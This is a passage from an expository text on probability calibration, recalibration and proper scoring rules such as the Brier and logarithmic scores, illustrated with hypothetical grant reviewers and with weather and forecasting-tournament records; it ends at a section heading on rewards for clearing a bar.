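The statistician Mark Schervish proved a general theorem that supports recalibration. It compares any forecaster with a *calibrated counterpart*, who groups the cases in the same way but replaces each probability the forecaster stated with the frequency of the outcome in the cases given that probability. Over a series of similar decisions, someone who acts on the counterpart's numbers does at least as well as someone who acts on the forecaster's.

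The reasoning resembles the proof of Good's theorem. A person who acts on the forecaster's number does the same thing in every case that shares it. Someone who acts on the counterpart's number also does the same thing in all those cases, but she chooses it using the group's actual frequency, so no other single act could have earned more. The word "similar" matters because the argument assumes that the costs and prizes are the same in every case. In the grant example, Dev's and Eli's counterparts are worth as much to the applicant as Ana, while Ben's and Cleo's are worth no more than having no reviewer.

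This seems to show that a miscalibrated source is always inferior to a calibrated one that could easily replace it. Seidenfeld replied that nobody can consult the calibrated source in time. Its numbers are the frequencies in the cases being decided, which become known only after the outcomes. When the applicant decides, she has only last year's frequencies as an estimate.

The difference can cost an applicant money. Suppose a reviewer is calibrated when she says 40%, and has said it ten times. There is about one chance in six that two or fewer of those ten drafts won. An applicant who then reads "40%" as 20% will lose an average of 10 on each draft she shelves. When the record is short, it is wiser to move only part of the way from the stated number towards the observed frequency. Seidenfeld's objection is weak against recalibrating Dev or Eli, provided that next year's drafts resemble last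 year's. Their numbers are wrong by far more than luck could explain in 50 drafts.

### What forecasters expect of themselves

So far the user has done the recalibrating. Perhaps a source should also recalibrate its own probabilities, but Dawid (1982) showed in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that this raises a puzzle.

Dawid imagines a weather forecaster who each day states the probability of rain for the next day, knowing how all his earlier forecasts turned out. The forecaster is *coherent*: his probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody could sell him a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. An examiner chooses a set of days on which to test him. She can use any rule, such as "days when he says about 30%" or "days that follow a wet day", provided that she decides whether to include each day before anyone knows its weather. Dawid proves that, if the set grows without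 limit, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the difference between the share of rainy days in it and his average forecast for those days shrinking to zero.

The proof uses each day's forecast error, which is 1 if it rains or 0 if it doesn't, minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, this error has an expected value of zero, given everything he knew when he made the forecast. Such errors sometimes run in one direction for a while, but he must be certain that their average tends to zero in the long run. So if the examiner tests him on the days when he says about 30%, he must be certain that, in the long run, it will rain on about 30% of them.

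The forecaster can learn surprisingly little about his own calibration from his results. Suppose that each day he names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum in Denver is equally likely to be above or below. Dawid shows that he must treat the results as independent tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum is above his figure on 80 of the first 100 days, he had given that result a chance of less than one in a billion. Yet on day 101 he still gives an even chance to the maximum being above his new figure, because he chose the figure to make the chances even. In Dawid's words, he must "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated".

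For the same reason, Dawid argues, a forecaster who recalibrates his own day-by-day forecasts is incoherent. If it has rained on only 20% of the days when he said 30%, he already knew this when he decided to say 30% today, so he can't then cite that record as a reason to say 20%. The applicant can recalibrate Eli's forecasts without being incoherent, because she never adopted his numbers as her own. A real forecaster who notices that it rains too rarely on his 30% days has probably discovered that he wasn't using all his evidence, which is a good reason to change his method even if this is a problem for the theory. Dawid thought it was a real problem, since no realistic forecaster is so sure of his own calibration.

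Seidenfeld concluded that the prospect of long-run calibration gives nobody a reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. Every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is almost certain that he will be calibrated in the long run, however much he disagrees with his rivals. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, likewise considers calibration, as a long-run property, unsuitable for comparing forecasters now. The applicant has to choose a reviewer this year and has only a finite record to go on.

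Finite records can still be useful for this purpose. Ana and Dev may have been equally sure of themselves before the trial year, but their results still distinguished them. However, a reviewer who knows she will get a calibration score based on a short run has a reason to change what she says.

### Scores that reward hedging

Suppose the institute announces that it will renew the contract of the reviewer with the lowest calibration score, and Ana believes that half the drafts have a 70% chance and half have a 10% chance. In the trial year her score was zero because the frequencies happened to match her numbers exactly. In a typical year luck will move them a little. If the drafts are independent, her expected score for honest reviews of 100 drafts is:

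0.5 × (0.7 × 0.3 / 50) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 0.003

If she copies Ben instead and says 40% for everything, all 100 drafts fall into one group. The share that wins in a group of 100 is steadier than the share in a group of 50, and her expected score is:

(50 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9) / 100² = 0.0015

Seidenfeld's objection to calibration in the short run is that a calibration score gives a forecaster a reason to set aside her most specific evidence and state the frequency in some broader class, because that frequency is easier to predict. Here, the forecaster halves her expected penalty by withholding everything she knows about individual drafts.

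Reviewers can also improve their calibration record by giving forecasts they don't believe. Suppose Ana has given nine drafts a 70% chance of winning, six of them have won, and she is certain the tenth will win. If she honestly says 100%, her record at 70% stays at six wins out of nine, or about 67%. If she says 70% instead, her record becomes seven out of ten, which matches her stated probability exactly, but the applicant gets a worse forecast.

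One defence is to test a source on more than one set of cases. Dawid's theorem covers any set the examiner can pick in advance, so a forecaster who uses all his information should expect to be calibrated on each. Someone who fakes a good overall curve has no such assurance. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who treats each day as an independent toss of the same biased coin and, after r successes in n days, puts the chance of another at (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the share of successes settles down, he will look calibrated overall, whatever the real pattern. The examiner can catch him by looking only at days that follow a success. In the place where it rains every other day, his forecasts approach 50%, but it never rains on the day after rain. Similarly, if Ana starts copying Ben, an examiner who looks only at the drafts from experienced teams will find that 70% win when Ana said 40%.

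In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure *truthful* if a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating her real probabilities. They found that the existing measures they examined were far from truthful. For some simple processes, a strategic forecaster could get a tiny penalty, or none, while an honest one would get a large penalty. They proposed a measure under which an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve.

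Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, removed the remaining incentive when a forecaster gives all her forecasts before learning any outcomes, as the reviewers do. Their measure splits the forecasts at a threshold into a low and a high group, adds up the errors within each group, squares each total and adds the squares, then averages the result over all thresholds. It works because the variances of independent outcomes add up. With a threshold of 50%, Ana's honest reviews have an expected penalty of 50 × 0.21 = 10.5 for the high group and 50 × 0.09 = 4.5 for the low group, or 15 in total. If she copies Ben, all 100 drafts fall into one group, and the expected penalty is still 15. Biased forecasts would add to the penalty, and rearranging the groups can't reduce it.

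So Ana no longer gains by hiding what she knows, but she gains nothing by revealing it, since she and Ben have the same expected penalty in this example. An institute that wants reviewers to work at telling drafts apart needs to reward something besides calibration.

### Calibration without knowledge

Ben needs to know at least the base rate. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that someone can become calibrated without knowing the base rate or assuming that a stable one exists.

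Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent who can choose any sequence of weather. If the forecaster's method involves no chance, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Every probability the forecaster states will then differ from the observed frequency by at least 50 percentage points. But if he can randomise his forecasts, and the opponent can't see the random result before choosing the weather, he can bring his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies.

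A simple method shows how this is possible. The forecaster uses only round numbers, say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each number, he tallies how many more or fewer rainy days have followed it than there should have been. If a number's tally is balanced, he forecasts that number. If none is balanced, it must have rained too often after forecasts of 0% and too rarely after forecasts of 100%, because the error can only go that way in each case. So somewhere on the list are two neighbours, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained too often after the lower number and too rarely after the higher one. He picks between these two at random, choosing the one with the smaller imbalance more often.

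Rain makes the tally worse if he said 40% and better if he said 50%, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right odds of saying each number, these effects almost cancel whether or not it rains, and the small remainder depends on how far apart the two numbers are. A finer list of possible forecasts therefore brings him closer to perfect calibration. The imbalances still fluctuate a little, but they grow more slowly than the number of days, so the gaps on his calibration curve shrink.

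The forecaster never looks at the sky and needs only his own past forecasts, the past weather and a source of random numbers. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) report that with known strategies, the calibration error after T forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, down to a chosen tolerance. They prove that in general no strategy can do better against an opponent who sees everything except the random choices. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many forecasts.

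The method also needs outcomes to arrive between forecasts, so a reviewer who has to rate 100 drafts before a single deadline couldn't use it. But over many rounds of applications, a reviewer who never opened a file could produce a respectable calibration curve. If success rates drifted from one round to the next and his tallies followed them, his numbers might even vary and track the outcome in the statistical sense. An applicant still couldn't use them to choose between two drafts in the same round.

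Testing a reviewer who hasn't read the drafts on several sets of cases won't necessarily expose him. Later theorems extended the result to many tests at once, including tests that select days based on what happened before. To expose him, the examiner needs information he doesn't have. For example, if she sorts the drafts by Ana's ratings, 70% of one group will win and 10% of the other, but he has no way to give the two groups different probabilities.

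A good calibration record therefore shows that people could have relied on the source's probabilities as stated, and gives them some reason to do so in similar cases. It isn't evidence of expertise, since quoting the base rate or reading numbers from a table of tallies would have produced the same record. A bad record that is long enough to rule out luck shows that the probabilities need adjusting before people use them. It doesn't show that the source is ignorant, since Dev knows as much about the drafts as Ana does.

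### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasting is the usual example of calibration in practice, and its conditions are close to those in Dawid's theorem. *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* recounts that the US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of rain to the public since 1965. Its forecasters make the same kind of judgement repeatedly and learn the outcome of each within a day or two.

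Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) brought together results from routine forecasting and from experiments in the United States. The forecasts of rain and of daily maximum and minimum temperatures were subjective, meaning that they expressed the forecasters' own degrees of belief. For temperature, a forecaster can give a range and a probability, such as a 75% chance that tomorrow's maximum in Denver will be between 63 and 67°F. The forecaster is calibrated if 75% of these 75% ranges contain the actual temperature. Murphy and Winkler concluded that weather forecasters can give such probabilities reliably, and meteorologists use "reliable" to mean calibrated.

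Dawid took the study to show that experienced weather forecasters are well calibrated on the whole, but pointed out that someone who always quoted the long-term frequency of rain would also be well calibrated. An earlier experiment in St. Louis came closer to testing whether forecasters could do more than that. According to *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (1974), one of its aims was to find out whether they could tell which places in their area were more likely to get rain.

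*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) uses a much larger record, almost 13 million rain forecasts from the National Weather Service and two companies, covering 734 American weather stations over two years. In the cooler half of the year, the Weather Service's next-day forecasts gave an average chance of 20.1%, and it rained in 21.8% of the periods they covered. Forecasts made three days ahead averaged 16.8%, and it again rained 21.8% of the time. In the warmer months, forecasts made three days ahead averaged 15.8%, and it rained 21.9% of the time.

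Each of these averages comes from more than 200,000 forecasts, so luck probably doesn't explain a gap of five or six points, even though neighbouring stations often get the same rain. The way the researchers collected the data may explain some of it. The Weather Service's web page didn't display chances of 0%, and usually didn't display 10% either, so Bickel and colleagues counted a missing number as 0%. When a forecaster thought the chance of rain was 10%, the data would therefore usually show 0%.

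Comparing averages is also a much weaker test than drawing a curve, because it puts every forecast into one bin, and Dev would pass it. The figures for CustomWeather, one of the two companies, show how little it can reveal. In the cooler months, its next-day forecasts averaged 27.6%, while rain fell on 30.7% of days. Its forecasts for two weeks ahead averaged 30.5%, which is almost exactly right, but a forecast made the day before is more useful to someone planning a picnic.

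## Proper scoring rules: rewarding an honest probability

A calibration score judges drafts in groups, so a reviewer can improve it by choosing which drafts get the same number. A *scoring rule* closes this loophole by grading each forecast separately. It sets a penalty for every combination of a stated probability and an outcome, and a source's score is its average penalty over all its cases. Lower scores are better. (Some authors use rewards instead of penalties, which only reverses the sign.)

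A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p can't reduce her expected penalty by stating a different number. It is *strictly proper* if every other number increases her expected penalty. Counting right calls is proper but not strictly proper. If Ana thinks a draft has a 70% chance, she expects to be right 70% of the time whether she says 51%, 70% or 100%, so she has no reason to state her exact belief.

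In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt to devise a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of properness in 1956.

### The Brier score

Let y be 1 if a draft wins and 0 if it loses. The *Brier score* of a stated probability r is the squared error (r − y)². If Ana says 70%, her penalty is 0.09 when the draft wins and 0.49 when it loses.

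Suppose she believes that the chance is p and says r. Her expected penalty is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report doesn't affect the second term, which depends only on how uncertain the draft is. The first term is zero if r = p and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. If she believes the probability is 70%, reporting it honestly gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 90% raises the penalty to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

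The expected penalty for dishonesty grows with the square of the gap between the probability Ana reports and the one she believes, so a small exaggeration adds little. Overstating a draft's chances by 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty, while overstating them by 20 points adds 0.04. The score therefore gives Ana little reason not to report a slightly higher probability if she has something else to gain from it.

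Published Brier scores come on two scales because some authors add the squared errors for "win" and "lose". This doubles every score, so the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, points out that the choice is a matter of tradition and doesn't affect properness.

### Rules that reward exaggeration

Squaring the error may look like an unnecessary complication. If the institute used the absolute error instead, the penalty would be 1 − r for a win and r for a loss, and the expected penalty would be:

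p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p)

This is a straight line in r. It slopes downwards if p is above 50%, so the best report is 100%, and upwards if p is below 50%, so the best report is 0%. When Ana believes 70%, her expected penalty is 0.42 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

Lindgren explains this by showing that absolute error is lowest, on average, at the median of the forecaster's beliefs. That suits a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, but a yes-or-no event has only two possible values, so its median is 0 or 1 unless the chances are exactly even.

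If an institute scored Ana by absolute error, she would report 100% and 0% instead of 70% and 10%. An applicant who believed her would still make the right choices if submitting cost $30,000. If it cost $80,000, the applicant would submit the drafts rated at 100% and lose an average of $10,000 on each. Recalibration would fix this as long as Ana had only two groups of drafts. But if some drafts had a 70% chance and others a 90% chance, she would report 100% for both, and no correction could separate them.

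Paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened has the same defect, because the payment equals 1 minus the absolute error. Lindgren gives another tempting but improper rule, this one for forecasts of a quantity. It adds the forecaster's stated variance to her squared error, apparently to punish vagueness, so she scores best by claiming no uncertainty.

### The logarithmic score

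The *logarithmic score* charges −ln r if the draft wins and −ln(1 − r) if it loses. The expected penalty is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope is:

(r − p) / (r(1 − r))

The slope is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it, so the penalty is lowest at r = p. I. J. Good proposed this rule in 1952, before his theorem about free information.

The two scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If a reviewer gives a draft a 99% chance of winning and it loses, her Brier penalty is 0.98 and her log penalty is 4.6. If she had said 99.9%, the Brier penalty would hardly change, but the log penalty would rise to 6.9. At 100% the log penalty is infinite, so her average log penalty would stay infinite however good her later forecasts were.

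There are infinitely many proper rules, and one construction produces them all. McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave a rigorous general version. It is easier to follow with rewards than with penalties. We draw any convex curve G, meaning one that never bends downwards, over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The height G(p) will be the expected reward of an honest forecaster with belief p. We then set the rewards so that a forecaster who believes p but says r expects:

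G(r) + (p − r) × G′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. The formula gives the height at p of the straight line that touches the curve at r. A convex curve never falls below such a line, so she can't expect more than G(p), which she gets by saying p. If the curve has no straight stretches, only saying p achieves this maximum, and the rule is strictly proper. Apart from some technical exceptions involving infinite scores, every proper rule for yes-or-no events has this form. The curve p² − p gives the Brier score, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the logarithmic score.

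### Splitting the Brier score

A proper score gives Ana a reason to be honest. In 1973 Murphy, the meteorologist who distinguished the three kinds of goodness in forecasts, split the Brier score into parts that show what it measures.

We first group the drafts by the number the reviewer gave them. In a group with stated probability r and win rate f, the average penalty is (r − f)² + f(1 − f), by the same algebra as before. Averaging the first term over all drafts gives the calibration score, which measures *miscalibration*. The second term measures how mixed each group is. Its average equals b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, minus the average of (f − b)². So:

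Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

*Uncertainty* is b(1 − b), which is 0.24 for this batch and the same for every reviewer. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's win rate and the base rate. It is zero only if every group wins at the base rate, so it measures tracking in the statistical sense.

| Reviewer | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration | Log score |
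|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.468 |
| Ben | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| Cleo | 0.24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 1.424 |
| Dev | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 1.381 |
| Eli | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.156 | 0.306 | 0.15 | 0.905 |

Unlike the calibration score, the Brier score separates Ana from Ben. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend it over calibration for testing experts, because expertise lies in sorting similar cases together. In their example, rain usually lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who notices this can give a high chance of rain after the first wet day and a low chance after the second. The days with the high forecast will then be mostly wet, and those with the low forecast mostly dry.

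The table also shows why the second claim of the thesis needs correcting, for scoring rules as well as for calibration. Dev has the worst Brier score, although his reviews contain as much information as Ana's. Ben scores better than both Dev and Eli, although his reviews don't distinguish between any two drafts. The total score measures how good the stated probabilities are, and resolution, which measures tracking, is only one part of it.

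An applicant who has to take reviewers at their word should compare their total scores. If she has their records and can recalibrate their estimates, she should compare their resolution instead. The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert say that statistical correction can always repair reliability (their word for calibration) but can't improve resolution.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score and shows that a better-informed source has better resolution, which agrees with Blackwell's ordering. For example, the assistant's error-prone copy of Ana's ratings has a resolution of about 0.058 instead of 0.09.

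With a short record, the split tends to overstate a source's resolution. Suppose a reviewer picks each of his ratings at random from ten numbers. Over 100 drafts, some groups will win more often than others by chance, and his measured resolution will average about 0.02, nearly a quarter of Ana's, though his true resolution is zero. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* explains that, for this reason, the split of an observed score overstates what recalibration could achieve.

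### When proper rules disagree

Dev ranks last under the Brier score, but Cleo ranks last under the log score. Cleo gave a 90% chance to 60 drafts that lost, while Dev gave a 10% chance to 35 drafts that won. These errors are equally large, and the log score penalizes them much more heavily than Dev's milder mistakes.

Proper scoring rules can disagree even about perfectly calibrated forecasters, such as Ana and Hana. Hana can pick out 20 certain winners and gives each of the other 80 drafts a 25% chance. Both have a Brier score of exactly 0.15, but Hana's log score of 0.450 is slightly better than Ana's 0.468. More data wouldn't settle which of them is better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that people therefore have to choose a rule that suits their purpose.

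The right proper score depends on the decisions the forecasts will guide. An applicant's payoff from acting on a reviewer's stated probability is a proper score, because no other probability gives her a higher expected payoff than the true one. This score varies with the cost of submitting. Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on work by Schervish, explain that the Brier score weights all such decisions equally, while the log score gives more weight to those where the best choice changes at a probability close to 0 or 1.

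That gives the Brier score a meaning in money. Suppose winning pays $100,000 and the cost of submitting is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. An applicant who takes a reviewer at face value then averages, in thousands of dollars per draft:

50 × (0.4 − Brier score)

She gets 12.5 with Ana or Hana, 8 with Ben and 4.7 with Eli. She loses 4.5 with Cleo and 5.5 with Dev. So Ana and Hana tie on average over many possible costs, even though one is better than the other at most individual costs.

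### Comparing scores fairly

A good score can also come from easy questions. Suppose a reviewer at another institute gives every application a 5% chance at a fund that accepts 5% of them. His Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, less than a third of Ana's, though he can't tell one draft from another. The difference comes entirely from the uncertainty term. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same cases. Even in weather forecasting, a score that is better for one place or season may be worse for another.

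Meteorologists often try to adjust for difficulty with a *skill score*, which compares a forecaster with a simple reference such as the long-run frequency:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score)

Ana's skill is 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.375, and the other institute's reviewer has a skill of zero. This comparison is more sensible, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. If the reference score depends on the same outcomes as the forecaster's, a given mistake lowers her skill score more in some years than in others, so she can raise her expected skill score by reporting probabilities that differ from her true ones. Murphy showed that for the Brier score this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

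Sources can also improve their scores by choosing which questions to answer. If Ana reviewed only the 50 drafts that she thinks have a 10% chance, her Brier score would be 0.09 instead of 0.15, though her judgement would be no better. A proper rule rewards honest forecasts on the cases she answers, but it doesn't stop her from skipping the hard ones. The institute could enter a forecast of 40% for every draft she skips. Her score would then be 0.195, so she would do better to review them all.

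### Contests

Suppose the institute spends its whole budget on one prize for the reviewer with the best Brier score. Each penalty still comes from a strictly proper rule, but the reviewers now want to finish first rather than minimise their expected penalty.

In the simplest case, ten reviewers compete to forecast whether one draft will win, and all believe it has a 70% chance. If everyone reports 70%, they tie, and each has a one in ten chance of the prize. A reviewer who reports 75% instead will finish first whenever the draft wins, which raises her chance of the prize to 70%. A rival can then overtake her by reporting 80%, so the reports drift upwards although nobody's belief has changed.

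Contests with more questions have a similar problem, because a prize for first place rewards a small chance of an outstanding score more than a reliably good score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) cites research showing that forecasters who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe, and adds that this happens in real competitions. Organisers still have a reason to offer one large prize, since it attracts more interest than small payments to everyone. But paying each forecaster according to her own score is a better way to elicit honest probabilities.

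### Calibeating

Recalibrating a source should lower its Brier score by the whole miscalibration term but, as noted earlier, the frequencies needed to do this are known only after the outcomes. Foster and Hart found a way around this problem for forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. They call it *calibeating*, which means beating a source's Brier score by at least its miscalibration.

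The simplest method is to replace each number the source gives with the frequency of the outcome on the *previous* occasions when it gave that number. Suppose the institute submits Dev's 100 drafts one at a time and hears back before sending the next. The first time he says "10%", the applicant has no record for that number, so she uses it as it stands. If that draft wins, she reads his second "10%" as 100%. If the second draft then loses, she reads his third "10%" as 50%. Her readings are erratic at first but soon settle near 70%. On average, her Brier score over the 100 drafts would be about 0.17, compared with Dev's 0.51 and the 0.15 she would get if she knew the true frequencies from the start.

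The excess over the ideal score shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln t)/t after t forecasts, and it is larger if the source uses many different numbers. Foster and Hart prove that this holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses, so next year's drafts don't have to resemble this year's.

This guarantee is limited because it only compares the applicant with the best fixed translation of Dev's numbers. If Dev stops swapping them halfway through, then over the whole period 40% of the drafts in each of his groups will win. The best fixed translation is then to read every number as 40%, which scores 0.24, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the applicant a better score in the long run.

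Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, asked whether these results depend on the Brier score. For calibration, they don't. A method that drives the ordinary calibration score to zero does the same for the miscalibration part of every bounded proper rule. (The log score isn't bounded, because its penalties can be infinite.)

Calibeating doesn't carry over in this way, as they show with an example of ten events, five of which happen. One forecaster gives five events a 20% chance, of which one happens, and the other five an 80% chance, of which four happen. The second forecaster gives six events a 50% chance, of which three happen, two events a 100% chance, both of which happen, and two events a 0% chance, neither of which happens. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. On the Brier scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the first scores 0.16 and the second 0.15, so the second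 calibeats the first. Under the spherical score, another bounded proper rule where lower is better here, the first does very slightly better, with 0.1754 against 0.1757.

The second forecaster hasn't used everything the first one knows. On three occasions she said 50% while he said 20%, and none of those events happened. Foster and Hart define *complete calibeating* as being calibrated within every combination of one's own number and the other source's number. This does carry over to all bounded proper rules. Someone who acts on the new forecasts would also gain nothing in the long run from seeing the old ones, whatever bounded payoffs their decisions have. This standard is demanding but useful for an applicant with two sources, because it checks whether the second source still adds anything to the first.

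The simple method of using past frequencies doesn't meet this standard. It calibeats under every proper rule whose penalties change smoothly enough with the forecast, but it can fail when a decision has a sharp threshold. Suppose submitting a draft costs $50,000, a reviewer says the same thing about every draft, and the drafts alternate between losing and winning, starting with a loss. The applicant starts with an estimate of 50% and submits whenever her estimate is at least that high. The first draft loses, so her estimate drops below 50% and she shelves the second, which would have won. That brings the past frequency back to exactly 50%, so she submits the third, which loses. She keeps submitting every loser and shelving every winner, losing an average of $25,000 per draft, even though her Brier score is close to 0.25, the best anyone could get by giving every draft the same estimate.

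### Do good scores last?

A past score helps the applicant choose a reviewer only if the reviewer's advantage continues. Luck affects Brier scores as it does calibration curves, but it takes few drafts to detect a large difference. Ana's advantage over Ben averages 0.09 per draft, which is twice its standard error after about 27 drafts.

Small differences take many more drafts to detect, especially if the reviewers rate different drafts. Suppose Ivy gives the same ratings as Ana, except that she says 60% where Ana says 70%. Her expected Brier score is 0.155, only 0.005 worse. If they review separate batches, each must rate more than 12,000 drafts before the difference reaches twice its standard error. If they review the same drafts and the institute compares their scores draft by draft, about 700 are enough, because a surprising result worsens both scores and mostly cancels out. Lindgren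 recommends using such paired differences to judge how uncertain a comparison is.

People are most likely to mistake luck for skill when they pick the best few from a large field. If 2,800 reviewers, all exactly as good as Ana, each rated a different set of 100 drafts, the top 2% would average about 0.10, against 0.15 for the whole field. The following year, their average would return to 0.15.

The best-known test of this with people came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament on world politics that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities for events that would be settled within months, and the organisers ranked them by Brier score. The top 2% earned the title of "superforecaster", which brought bragging rights and a paid trip to a conference, according to *Incentive-Compatible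 Forecasting Competitions*.

In the book *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and Dan Gardner report that the first year's superforecasters had a combined Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for everyone else. These scores are on the scale that runs to 2, so they equal 0.125 and 0.185 on the scale used for Ana. The difference by itself proves little, because the organisers chose the group for its good scores.

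The later years are much better evidence. Tetlock and Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. If only luck had separated the volunteers, about 2% would have stayed. The group's lead over the other forecasters also grew instead of shrinking. The organisers had by then put the superforecasters into teams together, which may explain some of that growth, so it isn't a clean measure of how well the first year's scores identified talent.

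Awarding a title to the top 2% also creates a contest, which may have tempted some volunteers to exaggerate their forecasts. But people who reached the top by gambling on extreme forecasts would usually have fallen from it when their luck changed, and most superforecasters stayed there. The tournament therefore gives good reason to trust a long scored record on questions like these, which many people answer and which resolve soon enough to score.

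## What happens when a source is also rewarded for approval

A proper scoring rule gives Ana a reason to be honest only if her score is all she cares about. Reviewers usually also want applicants to hire them again, and applicants like good news. How much this incentive damages the reviews depends on how much reviewers gain from approval compared with accuracy, and on what people approve of.

### Approval alone

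Suppose Cleo's only reward is the chance that the applicant will rehire her, and the applicant decides as soon as she has read the review. Let a(r) be the chance that she rehires Cleo after reading the number r. Cleo does best by reporting the r that makes a(r) largest. Since a(r) doesn't depend on the draft's chance of winning, this r is the same for a brilliant draft and a hopeless one. If applicants are most likely to rehire Cleo after reading 90%, she does best by giving every draft 90%.

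Applicants don't all want to hear the same thing, so Cleo may vary her reviews to suit them. Suppose half the applicants are confident and like to hear 90%, while the other half are nervous and distrust anything above 60%. If 60% of the confident applicants' drafts win and 20% of the nervous ones' do, Cleo's reviews track the outcome statistically. An institute that saw only her reviews could learn something from them. But each applicant already knows whether she is confident, so she learns nothing new about her draft from the review.

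### Inflation and pooling

Rewarding a source for approval can distort its signals in two ways that have very different consequences. Let r(p) be the number a source gives when it believes the chance of winning is p. The source *inflates* if r(p) is higher than p but different beliefs still lead to different numbers. It *pools* if it gives the same number to cases it could tell apart.

Eli inflates his estimates, saying 95% for the good group and 60% for the bad one. If Cleo can tell the drafts apart, she is pooling them. Her record doesn't show whether she can, because a reviewer who knew nothing about the drafts and said 90% every time would have the same record.

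With a long enough record, a reader can correct inflated reports by recalibrating them, but can't separate cases that the source pooled by giving them the same report. In Blackwell's terms, this pooling garbles the source's information.

### A steady reward for good news

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who receive a proper score but also care about what people do with their forecasts. In one example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, but will rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback from the rental. Similarly, a member of a hiring committee might misstate the odds that a candidate will take another job, to help the candidate he prefers.

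The simplest case is a benefit that rises steadily with the number the source gives. Suppose a reviewer pays a Brier penalty for error and gains k × r from saying r, because applicants like her a little more for every extra percentage point. If she believes p, her expected reward, leaving out a part she can't affect, is:

kr − (r − p)²

This is largest at r = p + k/2, so she adds k/2 to every number. If k is 0.3, Ana says 85% where she believes 70%, and 25% where she believes 10%. Her reviews still separate the two groups, and an applicant can recover her beliefs by subtracting 15 points. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026, preprint) notes that under the Brier score, publishing this constant would restore calibration for every reader of the reports.

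Even a tiny benefit causes some inflation, because the Brier penalty for a small exaggeration is even smaller than the benefit. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strictly proper score stays strictly proper only if the added benefit is the same for every report. Once applicants routinely subtract 15 points to correct for inflation, a reviewer who honestly says 70% will seem to mean 55%, so honesty puts her at a disadvantage.

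The scale also has a top. With k at 0.3, a reviewer who believes 85% says 100%, and so does one who believes 95%, so a steady benefit causes pooling among the best drafts. The logarithmic score avoids this as long as k is below 1, because its penalty for a wrong 100% is infinite. The applicant can then recover the reviewer's belief from any report r:

p = r − kr(1 − r)

With the same k, Ana would say about 76% and 14%. The correction is largest for reports near 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%.

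Eli adds 25 points to one group and 50 to the other, which doesn't fit a Brier penalty combined with a benefit that rises at a constant rate. The additions would fit a benefit that rises twice as steeply around 60% as around 95%, perhaps because applicants care more about escaping bad news than about hearing excellent news. A reader who knew how steeply the benefit rises at each forecast could work out the corrections in advance, but otherwise she needs Eli's record.

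### A reward for clearing a bar

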